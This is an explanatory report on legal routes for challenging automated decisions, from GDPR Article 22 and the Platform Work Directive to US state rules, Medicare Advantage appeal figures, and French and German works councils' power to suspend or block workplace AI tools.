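A request to reopen one decision can include much less than the Vienna expert's list. The person needs to identify the decision and point to something specific that may be wrong. They should ask for any missing item in writing and keep any refusal, because the Houston teachers made progress by proving that they could not check their scores.

For one decision, a challenger needs:

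- the decision, its date and the name of the organization that took it;
- some sign that a system was involved, such as a notice, a register entry or a reply to an access request;
- the personal data that the system used;
- the score, ranking or flag it produced, and whether an employee could overrule it;
- the main reasons for the result, preferably including what would have changed it;
- the error or unfair rule that the person wants somebody to examine.

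A challenge to the whole system also needs:

- the names of the provider and deployer, the version of the system and the dates of its use;
- several cases with the same fault, or figures that compare the results for different groups;
- the technical specification and any test results;
- an expert who can interpret these documents, which a German works council can obtain at the employer's expense;
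- inspection of the code by that expert, a regulator or a court, if the documents cannot settle the question.

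## Challenging a single decision

Someone who has this evidence can ask the organization to look at its decision again. Suppose that a delivery platform's software suspects a courier of fraud and the platform blocks her account. If everything works, her challenge has five steps:

1. The platform tells her that it has blocked the account, that software played a part, and where she can object.
2. She asks for a review. She explains that the app recorded the wrong location for a delivery, and attaches a photograph of the parcel at the right door.
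3. An employee with the power to unblock the account examines the decision afresh, including the photograph, which the software never had.
4. The employee sends her a written reply that deals with the wrong location.
5. If she was right, the platform reopens the account, deletes the fraud flag and pays her for the work she lost.

In practice, many challenges fail partway through. The courier may never learn that software was involved, or the employee who answers her may only be able to repeat what is on the screen.

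### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are "based solely on automated processing". An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 22(3), an organization that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human at the organization to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. The organization normally has a month to respond, as with an access request.

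Article 22(3) contains no list of what the reviewer must examine and no test for when a decision has to change. The right to contest also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank whose clerk clicks "refuse" whenever a credit score is low could therefore argue that the clerk made the decision and the customer has no right to contest it.

In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) made that argument much harder to defend. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept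 the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

OQ therefore risked having nobody to challenge, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that heard her case found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so it made no difference that a bank employee might be involved later.

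The ruling kept "solely" as strict as before, but treated an earlier step, in which no human was involved, as the decision. The same reasoning could cover a company that sells rankings of job applicants, if employers almost never interview anyone near the bottom. It probably would not help an applicant whose ranking was one of several things an employer seriously considered. Cases between these two are open to dispute because the Court set no figure for how often customers must follow a score before it becomes decisive.

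The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had left this change out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until those negotiations produce a new law, people can rely on Article 22 as it stands.

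### When a human only signs off

A company can also involve a human who adds nothing to the process. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this issue in April 2023, in a case that drivers had brought against Uber with their union's support. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which specialist staff then investigated. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

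Uber had not shown the appeal court how qualified its staff were or what they had examined, and there was no sign that they had talked to the drivers before deactivating them. The court considered the staff's involvement little more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. On the same day, it ruled that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to give drivers meaningful information about its automated use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles.

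The Uber ruling helps challengers because the company had to show that its human review was real. Drivers could hardly have proved that it wasn't, since they couldn't know what happened in Uber's offices. To win such a case, a company will now need records of who reviewed each file, what they looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

Even a reviewer with time, training and authority can miss a wrong decision by checking only the data the software used. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a report on a workshop about government AI, gives the example of a disability benefit that the law grants for "medical necessity". Software might estimate necessity from a fixed set of factors. If the reviewer only checks that the software had the right values for those factors, an applicant with an unusual condition will lose again. The workshop's organizers therefore recommend letting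 applicants present anything relevant to the legal standard, including factors that the software ignored.

This kind of review is slow, and organizations often buy software to avoid paying people to read files. Reviewers also tend to trust a computer's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. A simple precaution would be to have the reviewer read the person's evidence and reach a provisional view before seeing the score.

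### How closely the law should direct the reviewer

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who argue for a right to contest AI decisions in the United States, classify such rights by two features. One is whether the law lays down the procedure in detail or leaves it to the organization. The other is whether the law provides only a procedure or also defines what the person is entitled to. They illustrate the possible combinations with four existing schemes, which ask quite different things of the reviewer:

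- American copyright law has a detailed procedure for material that users post online. A website removes the material after a complaint. If the user objects, the website generally restores it within 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. Its staff follow the steps and don't have to decide who is right.
- The Fair Credit Billing Act, a US law on credit card bills, combines a detailed procedure with defined rights. The card company must investigate a disputed charge by a deadline, and the law lists what counts as a billing error. The reviewer has to find out whether there was one.
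- Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires a chance to contest the decision but leaves the procedure open. The organization designs its own review and largely chooses what the reviewer considers.
- The European "right to be forgotten" defines an entitlement but gives little direction on procedure. When someone asks a search engine to remove a link to a page about them, the reviewer must weigh that person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page.

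Deadlines are easy to enforce, but a reviewer can meet every deadline without thinking about the case. If the law also defines what the person is entitled to, the reviewer can measure the decision against that definition, and a court can use it to check the result afterwards. A good law on loan, job and benefit decisions would therefore include both deadlines and a defined entitlement, as the Fair Credit Billing Act does.

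That act also protects the customer during the review, because she may withhold the disputed amount until the card company has investigated. Similar protection would be harder to provide for most AI decisions. A lender can easily wait two months for a payment, but it cannot provisionally grant a mortgage. Blocked accounts and reduced benefits are more like the disputed charge, since the organization can restore what the person had before during the review.

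### Linking one worker's challenge to the whole system

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, both sets deadlines and imposes a duty to change the system. It covers people who get their work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. Its main rules on algorithms apply to the self-employed as well as to employees. They avoid the problem with "solely" because they cover any system used to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect these people. Such decisions include who gets which assignment, what it pays and whose account the platform suspends.

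Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate the courier's account. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can also get an explanation of any decision that the software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary training and authority. If she then asks for a review, the platform must send her a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. A representative can make the request for her where national law allows it.

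If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. The correction is due within two weeks of the decision, but the reply is due within two weeks of the request, so the correction can be due before the reply. If she asks for a review ten days after the platform blocks her account, the correction is due on day 14 and the reply on day 24. In the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union requires only that the correction come without undue delay, so it would help if national lawmakers clarified the deadline. Two weeks is a long time for a courier with no other income, and the directive does not oblige the platform to reopen her account during the review.

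After an infringement, the platform must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in the future, including, if appropriate, modifying the system or no longer using it. Suppose the courier proves that the app misreads locations inside large apartment blocks and that this led the platform to violate her rights. She should get her account back, and the platform should fix the fault for everyone who delivers to such buildings. Her challenge to a single decision thus extends to the system itself, without requiring her to find other victims.

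A platform can have the same duty even if nobody complains. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated and software-supported decisions affect workers. It must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which may mean modifying or discontinuing the system. The employees who carry out the evaluation must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The workers' representatives receive the results.

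The main weakness is that the platform is the first to judge its own conduct. It decides whether it infringed a right and whether changing the system would be "appropriate". The duty to correct a decision also does not apply if the decision was foolish or unkind but infringed no right.

A courier who disagrees has to go to court or to an authority, but the directive helps her there. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Her representatives and organizations with a legitimate interest can take part in proceedings on her behalf. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The platform must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other, so couriers at the same apartment block could discover that they share a problem.

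The directive's review rules don't cover self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. They have to use that regulation's complaint procedures instead. The directive also leaves out employees of ordinary firms, such as warehouse workers whose shifts are assigned by similar software, unless lawmakers extend its rules to all workers.

Very few platform workers can use the new rules yet. Member states had to write them into national law by 2 December 2026. Two days after the deadline, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so in time. About ten others had finished public consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli,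 2026), published the day before the deadline, counted only three states, without Lithuania. It put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million.

*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labor laws. The directive forbids governments from using it to justify lowering the general level of protection. But directives bind governments, so a courier generally cannot enforce one against a private company until her country has passed its own law. Until then, she can use Article 22 of the GDPR and rely on the reasoning in the Uber case.

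### Appeal rights in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, covers consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about a consumer, so, like the Platform Work Directive, it can cover decisions in which a human also took part.

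A company must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The consumer may ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human meaningfully review and reconsider the decision. But the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies will probably argue that it is unreasonable to pay an employee to reconsider a small loan or a cheap insurance policy. Software makes such decisions in large numbers, so the exception could become very wide.

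The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation. Until 2030, though, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. A company that wrongly refuses a review can therefore often avoid a penalty by carrying out the review within those 60 days.

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules generally let people opt out of such decisions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

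The Californian rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If an employee understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and can change the result, neither the rules nor their right to appeal applies. Colorado's law covers more decisions, but a company can more easily resist its right to a review. In both states a company can reduce its legal risk by having a competent person look at each case properly before deciding, which would be better for most applicants than an appeal.

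### How many errors appeals correct

Even a well-designed right of appeal corrects only the errors that people pursue. A simple formula gives the number:

errors corrected = decisions × error rate × share who notice × share who appeal × share who win

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% of them, or 5,000, wrong. If half the people affected notice the error, a fifth of those appeal and 60% of the appeals succeed, the organization corrects 300 errors. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 500, because the other 4,500 errors are never appealed. Clearer notices and easier appeals could therefore correct more errors than better reviewers would.

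Unusually good figures exist for appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide health coverage under the US program for older and disabled people. These insurers require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, found that they wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so about 9% of all denials were reversed at least in part.

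Insurers use AI for some of this work, and the figures combine denials that involved AI with those that did not. They are useful here because they show how seldom people appeal, even when they have been told about a refusal that affects their health.

The error rate among all denials is unknown. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% reversal rate may not apply to denials that nobody appealed. KFF also points out that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked a document. The table shows the results for three possible error rates, on the generous assumption that every reversal corrected a real error.

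| Share of denials that were wrong | Wrong denials | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 820,000 | 380,000 | 440,000 |
| 50% | 2.05 million | 380,000 | 1.67 million |
| 80% | 3.28 million | 380,000 | 2.9 million |

Even at the lowest of these rates, more than half the errors remain. The corrections also come late, since patients may have to wait for treatment during the appeal.

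KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for 2025. The lower reversal rate does not necessarily mean that appeals now succeed less often, because the newer data cover fewer insurers and only standard requests.

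Patients won less often in two other parts of the American system. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. One possible reason is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds a denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully the first time. The three programs differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of that effect. Automatic referral also spares sick people the effort of appealing a second time.

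### Whether appeals reveal a faulty system

Lawfare's workshop report points out that an appeal can expose a fault that affects many people, and that finding such errors can save an agency money in the long run. The courier's photograph concerns one delivery, but an engineer who investigates it may discover that the app gets the location of every parcel in the building wrong. If a high proportion of appeals succeed, a manager should also suspect the original decisions.

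But organizations can also use individual corrections to hide a fault. SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer the German court's questions, partly because it had already erased the score OQ was disputing. The CJEU rejected this argument, and its ruling affected credit scoring across Europe. If SCHUFA had succeeded, everyone except OQ would still have had to argue about whether a score was a decision.

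Most people who challenge a decision want their own loan, job or treatment, and will sensibly accept it when the organization gives in. Giving in can be cheaper for the organization than repairing the system. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment and the patient does nothing, the insurer saves money. Even if the insurer didn't plan this, the saving gives it less reason to find out why the system made the mistake.

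Success rates alone are also hard to interpret. In 2024 the insurer Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials. It may have been refusing treatments it should have approved, or doctors may have been sending it incomplete forms. Insurers don't have to publish the reasons for reversals or the treatments involved, so outsiders can't tell. A low number of appeals can mean that people are satisfied, that they don't know they can appeal or that they have given up.

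Appeals therefore reveal system faults mainly when somebody records why each decision changed and looks for the same cause in other cases. If a reviewer finds that the app misreads locations in one building, the platform should search its records for other couriers it blocked there and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to prevent similar decisions but doesn't expressly require this search. A courier who lost her account to the same fault a year earlier and never challenged it could stay blocked even after the platform fixed the app.

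## Stopping a workplace system through the works council

A works council can act for the whole workforce before an AI system has made any decisions, whereas an individual can appeal only after a decision. In France, the council can ask a judge to suspend an AI tool until the employer has consulted the council. In Germany, it can refuse consent to many tools, and the employer then needs a binding ruling before using them.

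Both powers depend on having a council. The French consultation right applies in companies with at least 50 employees. In Germany, employees can elect a council in any establishment with five or more permanent staff, but recent surveys by the Institute for Employment Research found councils in fewer than a tenth of eligible private establishments. These tend to be large, so they employ about two-fifths of the workers. The other workers would have to elect a council first. According to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a newly elected council can then claim its rights over monitoring systems that the employer already uses.

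### How consultation works in France

Article L. 2312-8 of the French Labour Code requires an employer to inform and consult the council about "the introduction of new technologies". It must also consult the council about any important change to working conditions or to health and safety. If everyone follows the rules, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before deciding to use the tool, the employer gives the council precise written information and enough time to study it.
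2. The council may appoint an expert. If the employer has left something out, the council can ask a judge to order it to supply the missing information.
3. The council gives its opinion. This can delay the tool by a month, or two months with an expert, according to an article on Mondaq.
4. The employer responds to the council's comments and explains what it has done about them. It may then introduce the tool, even if the council opposed it.

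If the employer skips the procedure or starts using the tool before it ends, the council can ask for an urgent court order. The judge can intervene when the employer has obviously broken the law, even if the parties still have a serious dispute. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge can order the consultation, suspend the tool until the consultation has taken place and set a daily penalty for disobedience. The law firm Ogletree notes that obstructing a works council is also a criminal offence.

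In disputes about AI so far, employers have mostly argued that they had no duty to consult. Some said they were only testing the tool, and others said it was nothing new or did not affect anyone's work.

### When a trial counts as deployment

On 14 February 2025, the court in Nanterre, near Paris, considered a company's trial of AI tools in the first French ruling on consultation about AI. The company had presented several new AI applications to its works council in January 2024. It offered to inform the council but not to consult it, and the council sued in June, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by the law firm CMS. The company eventually opened a consultation, but it had already begun using the tools. In court it argued that it was still experimenting with them and had not yet introduced them, the law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) reports.

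The judge concluded that the company had begun deploying the tools, based on how many people had them. Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, which detects forged documents. The company had also trained its whole communications department to use Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. After several months, all the employees concerned had used the tools at least to some extent. The judge suspended the project until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

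A year later a trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 went the other way. The employer had offered Copilot to volunteers for four months. The council appointed an expert, which it could do only if the employer had a duty to consult, and the dispute came before the Paris court. On 10 February 2026 the court sided with the employer. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* gives two reasons, either of which would have been enough:

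- The trial was short and voluntary, and the employer had not yet decided whether to deploy Copilot.
- The likely effects were too small. Copilot was not meant for particular tasks or jobs and did not change how the company organized work. The council feared that jobs would disappear or become more intense, but the court considered this hypothetical.

The council argued that Copilot was an important change to working conditions, but did not rely on the separate ground of new technology. CMS thinks relying on it would have made no difference, because an employer has to consult only about technology with foreseeable effects on work. That view is open to doubt, because five months earlier another judge of the same court ordered a consultation about an optional AI platform whose effects on jobs were still unclear. However, that platform had about 800 users and no end date.

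A council that hears about a trial should ask the employer in writing when it will end, who is taking part and who the employer plans to train. If the answers later change, the council has evidence that the trial has become a deployment.

A works council can also act too early. In *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), a case unrelated to AI, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, accepted that a council could not yet appoint an expert. Konbini, a digital media company, planned to dismiss nine employees, including a quarter of its journalists, and the council wanted the expert to study the effects on the remaining staff. But Konbini had not planned any new way of organizing the newsroom, and the project was still only an outline. A council facing an AI project can have the same difficulty, since it may learn of the plan before anyone has decided what the tool will do. The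 best time to act is probably after the employer has chosen the tool and its main uses but before it gives staff access.

### What counts as new technology

On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil, also near Paris, became the first to rely expressly on the words "new technologies" in an AI case, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. A trade press company had introduced AI tools to help its journalists draft articles and had repeatedly refused to consult its works council. The judge thought it beyond serious dispute that AI was a new technology and that using it in the press was likely to affect journalists' working conditions. The judge suspended use of the tools until the consultation ended, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*.

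The Paris Court of Appeal took a similar view on 21 May 2026. *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), by the French law firm Flichy Grangé, reports that a specialist media company had issued a policy on general tools such as ChatGPT and put an editorial assistant on its intranet that could transcribe recordings, rewrite text and suggest headlines. The court held that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees have already used AI on their own initiative. The assistant was likely to change the nature and number of the journalists' tasks, so the court ordered the company to suspend the tools until it had consulted the council.

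This ruling is the most authoritative of the French AI rulings because the others come from first-instance judges deciding urgent requests. Its facts are very close to those in Créteil and may come from the same dispute, so the two rulings may not be independent support for the broad reading.

In the 2025 Paris case, the public broadcaster France Télévisions had introduced two tools, and the judge treated them differently. The first was Raiponse, a chatbot that had answered employees' questions on topics such as leave and pay since November 2022. The council had given an opinion on it before it launched. In March 2025 the company replaced the software with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and added more topics. The judge held that the company did not have to consult the council again. The old version had answered about 85% of questions correctly, so wrong answers were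 not a new risk, and the council had not identified any new function likely to affect employees.

That conclusion is debatable. Older chatbots typically match a question to a prepared answer, while a language model writes a new one. An employee may find it harder to spot a mistake in fluent, personalized advice, but the council would have needed examples to show this. The company also argued that it could not suspend the new version because the supplier had stopped supporting the old one, though the judge did not have to decide that point. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4o, a company that rents its software may have no earlier version to return to.

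The second tool, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to commercial AI models and let them build their own assistants to automate tasks. About 800 people had been using it since spring 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone. France Télévisions said MedIAGen was optional and merely made existing tools safer. But it had never consulted the council about MedIAGen, and its own documents described "operational efficiency" as an aim. The judge ordered the company to consult the council and suspend the deployment.

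The Paris judge also explained why the threshold is low. Before 2018, French law required consultation only on an "important" technology project likely to affect matters such as pay, training or working conditions. The current article mentions new technologies without those qualifications. The judge concluded that the council only has to show a likely effect on employees, even if that effect is not major.

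On 29 January 2026 the Nanterre court went further and ordered a consultation about software that did much the same as the software it replaced. Employees in two business units of CS Group France, an IT company, had used WHOZ to record their skills and help them produce CVs. When the license expired, the company chose Cornerstone Skills and Napta to replace it. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge found that WHOZ already used AI and that the new programs did not do substantially more.

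CS Group planned to extend the programs to all employees and to use the data in annual appraisals, training plans and project assignments. It told the court that employees would be free not to use the programs, but according to the minutes of a September 2025 council meeting, management had said adoption would be "inevitable". The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the deployment.

CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* observes that the judge cared more about the software's effects than about whether the technology was new, and calls some of the reasoning in these cases legally questionable. The criticism has some merit, since the legal provision's other ground, an important change to working conditions, would have suited these facts better. The result still seems right, because a program that helps someone write a CV affects her differently when her manager uses it to appraise her.

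### A working test for French councils

These rulings suggest how a council can judge its chances, though they do not form a settled rule. The most important question is what will change for employees. *Workplace transformation* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, finds that French courts consider changes to working conditions (including the type and amount of work), the number of employees affected, and whether the project will last. A council therefore has a strong case if the employer will use the tool's data in appraisals or if the tool takes over part of people's jobs. Its case is weak if a few volunteers are trying out a general assistant for a fixed period.

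Three employers lost despite common defenses. MedIAGen was optional, employees at the media company had already tried AI themselves, and CS Group's old software had similar functions. An earlier consultation on the same tool is a better defense, and it helped France Télévisions in the dispute over Raiponse.

The council should collect the employer's presentations, training plans and meeting minutes, because judges have relied heavily on them. It should also ask the judge to suspend the use of the system, as the Créteil judge did. The Paris judge suspended the "deployment" of MedIAGen and didn't expressly say whether the 800 people who already had it had to stop using it.

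### What a suspension does not give

A suspension gives the council time and a chance to be heard, but it doesn't let the council refuse the tool. After the consultation, the employer can switch the tool back on unchanged. The judge also examines only whether the employer should have consulted the council. The judge could therefore suspend a harmless program over a missed consultation, and would not stop an employer that had followed the procedure from using one that ranks employees unfairly.

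The urgent procedure can also be slow. The Nanterre council sued in June 2024 and got its order eight months later. France Télévisions' council waited about four months. CS Group's council obtained an early hearing and had a ruling within ten weeks. The company voluntarily paused the deployment in the meantime.

The penalties are modest for a large employer. CS Group faced €500 a day for failing to open the consultation and another €500 a day for failing to suspend the software. Both stop after 90 days, so the most it could have to pay is:

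2 × €500 × 90 = €90,000

In the first Nanterre case, the council asked for €50,000 a day for each violation, and the judge set €1,000. France Télévisions risked €1,500 a day for up to six months if it didn't start the consultation, and a separate penalty if it didn't suspend MedIAGen. Few companies are likely to defy a court openly over an AI tool when they could lawfully use it again after a month or two of consultation. But such a short delay also limits the concessions the council can demand.

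Consultation can still change a project, because the council gets written information, can consult an expert and may persuade the employer to drop a poorly thought-out use. Freshfields reports that some French companies have signed agreements that set up an AI committee and specify what information the council will receive at each stage. Employers have an incentive to sign these agreements because a lawsuit during a launch is more disruptive than consulting the council beforehand.

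### How consent works in Germany

German works councils have a stronger right under Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers the introduction and use of technical devices that monitor employees' behavior or performance. Freshfields explains that German labor courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers virtually any use of AI. Even a writing assistant can be covered if the employer can see who used it and when.

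A typical case proceeds as follows:

1. The employer informs the council while it is still planning the tool, and discusses the likely effects on employees' work.
2. The council may bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021 it has not had to prove that it needs one to assess AI, although it must still agree with the employer on who the expert is and what they will cost.
3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement. It might limit what the tool records, say who may see the records and ban their use in appraisals, and it can include a clause on reviewing the tool later.
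4. If they cannot agree, either side can call in a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote if they remain deadlocked. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement.

The employer may use the tool only after that. Freshfields estimates that the process takes from a few weeks to several months, and says that a general agreement on AI makes negotiations over each new tool easier.

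If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labor court for an injunction. According to Covington, the court can stop a planned launch or suspend a system already in use until the procedure is complete. It may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. That would matter, for example, to a warehouse worker disciplined for ignoring a route the software chose.

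The committee may approve a tool over the council's objections, so the council cannot necessarily keep it out permanently. But the employer must offer terms that either the council or a neutral chair will accept, rather than simply wait as it can in France. This requirement gives the council a reason to negotiate details such as how long the tool keeps its records.

The right also has gaps, because it mainly covers monitoring. A German council may therefore have more control over a tool's usage logs than over job losses the tool causes. If an AI system will take over most of a department's work, this may count as a "change in operations", and the employer must then negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to make the change. The council cannot force an agreement on those questions. It can only insist on a social plan, which softens the consequences with severance pay or retraining.

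Other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps. The employer needs the council's consent to set principles for assessing employees or guidelines for selecting them, for instance if it wants software to help choose whom to make redundant. The council also has a say on health and safety. If an AI tool doubles the checking work of a clerk at a private hospital, she could ask her council to use that right, but the council would probably need evidence of a specific risk to her health.

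Public authorities have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) points out in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the law for federal authorities does not contain the AI provisions of the Works Constitution Act, and some observers have called on lawmakers to add them.

### ChatGPT on private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labor Court considered a case where the stronger German right did not apply. The employer, which Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe as a global manufacturer of medical technology, had published guidelines allowing employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Use was voluntary and through a web browser, and employees had to open private accounts at their own expense. The group works council demanded that the employer block ChatGPT and applied for an injunction when the employer refused.

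The court rejected the application on 16 January. According to Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, who obtained the decision for the employer, it considered each of the council's possible rights:

- The council has a say in rules about conduct in the workplace. The court found that the guidelines dealt only with how employees did their work, and the council has no such right over that.
- The employer could not see what employees did in their private accounts, so ChatGPT was not a monitoring device. Browser records might reveal that someone had used it, but the council had already signed an agreement on browsers.
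- The council had not shown a concrete danger to health.
- The employer did have to inform and consult the council about AI, but a breach of that duty does not entitle the council to an injunction.

*ArbG Hamburg* (2024), by the German law firm Loschelder, warns employers not to treat the decision as a general permission. A company that provides the tool can often analyze how employees use it. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, is usually part of the company's office software, so the council's consent would be necessary. The Hamburg decision therefore covers a rather unusual arrangement. Oddly, it means that an employer needs the council's consent if it provides company accounts, but not if it leaves employees to pay for their own.

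The French media company had also regulated ChatGPT through a policy, and its council obtained a suspension. The comparison is imperfect because the company also had its own editorial assistant. Still, the weaker French right can apply where the stronger German one does not, because French judges consider whether a tool affects people's work, while the German provision covers tools that can monitor them. A council in either country would be better off with the French test and the German power to withhold consent.

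### Workplaces managed through an app

Before a German council can use any of these rights, employees have to be able to elect it, which the law lets them do for an establishment or a sufficiently independent part of one. This became a problem for couriers whose work an app organizes. Regional labor courts in Schleswig-Holstein (August 2024), Hamburg (November 2024) and Cologne (March 2025) ruled against separate councils for such workplaces. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025), summarized the rulings as requiring human managers on site.

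The Federal Labor Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, decided three such cases on 28 January 2026. They concerned a food delivery company that has offices in its "hub cities" but only couriers in its "remote cities". Couriers in Kiel, a remote city, had elected a works council in March 2023. The Kiel couriers dealt with the company mainly through an app and email. Coordinators in a hub city handled their sick notes and holidays, revised their shift plans, and decided on warnings and dismissals, as they also did for couriers elsewhere.

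The full text of the Kiel ruling, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 28. Januar 2026* (2026), is slightly less strict than that summary of the earlier cases. The managers do not have to be in Kiel, but somebody must manage Kiel as a separate unit, and nobody did. The court reasoned that a council needs a counterpart with authority to make decisions. The councils had argued that the couriers' common interests should be enough, but the court replied that interests differ and change, so nobody could reliably say which workers belonged to which council. It would not relax the definition to account for digitalization unless the legislature changed the law.

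The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* reports that the councils considered an on-site manager irrelevant because the company managed the couriers through their phones. The Federal Labor Court answers part of this argument well, since a council in Kiel could achieve little if nobody was responsible for negotiating with it. But the court's test also lets a company influence how many councils it faces. If the company puts one team in charge of several cities, the couriers in those cities cannot elect separate councils.

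The couriers still have some representation. *Germany* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, explains that they count as part of the nearest hub or of the central operation. The council there can demand a say over the app on their behalf. But that council may know less about their problems, and couriers in a remote city may find it harder to get elected to it.

Eurofound also reports that the councils' appeals failed, but the Federal Labor Court sent part of the Kiel case back to the lower court. An employee who was not a lawyer had signed the company's challenge to the election there, and the lower court had to check whether he had received authority to sign it before the two-week deadline passed. The Kiel council could therefore stay in place, but under the ruling its members' successors would have no right to a separate council unless the company reorganizes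 or the law changes.

The law may change, but the pressure is mostly for faster procedures. Covington reports that the governing coalition wants to make it easier and quicker for employers to introduce AI while respecting councils' rights, and expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. In September 2026 employers were calling for reform because they found co-determination too slow and sometimes too extensive, according to Tageblatt's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The delivery company Lieferando asks for quicker and more flexible procedures in its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Betriebsverfassungsgesetz modernisieren und an das digitale Zeitalter anpassen* (2024). Such a law could shorten negotiations over an AI tool without giving the couriers in Kiel a council of their own.

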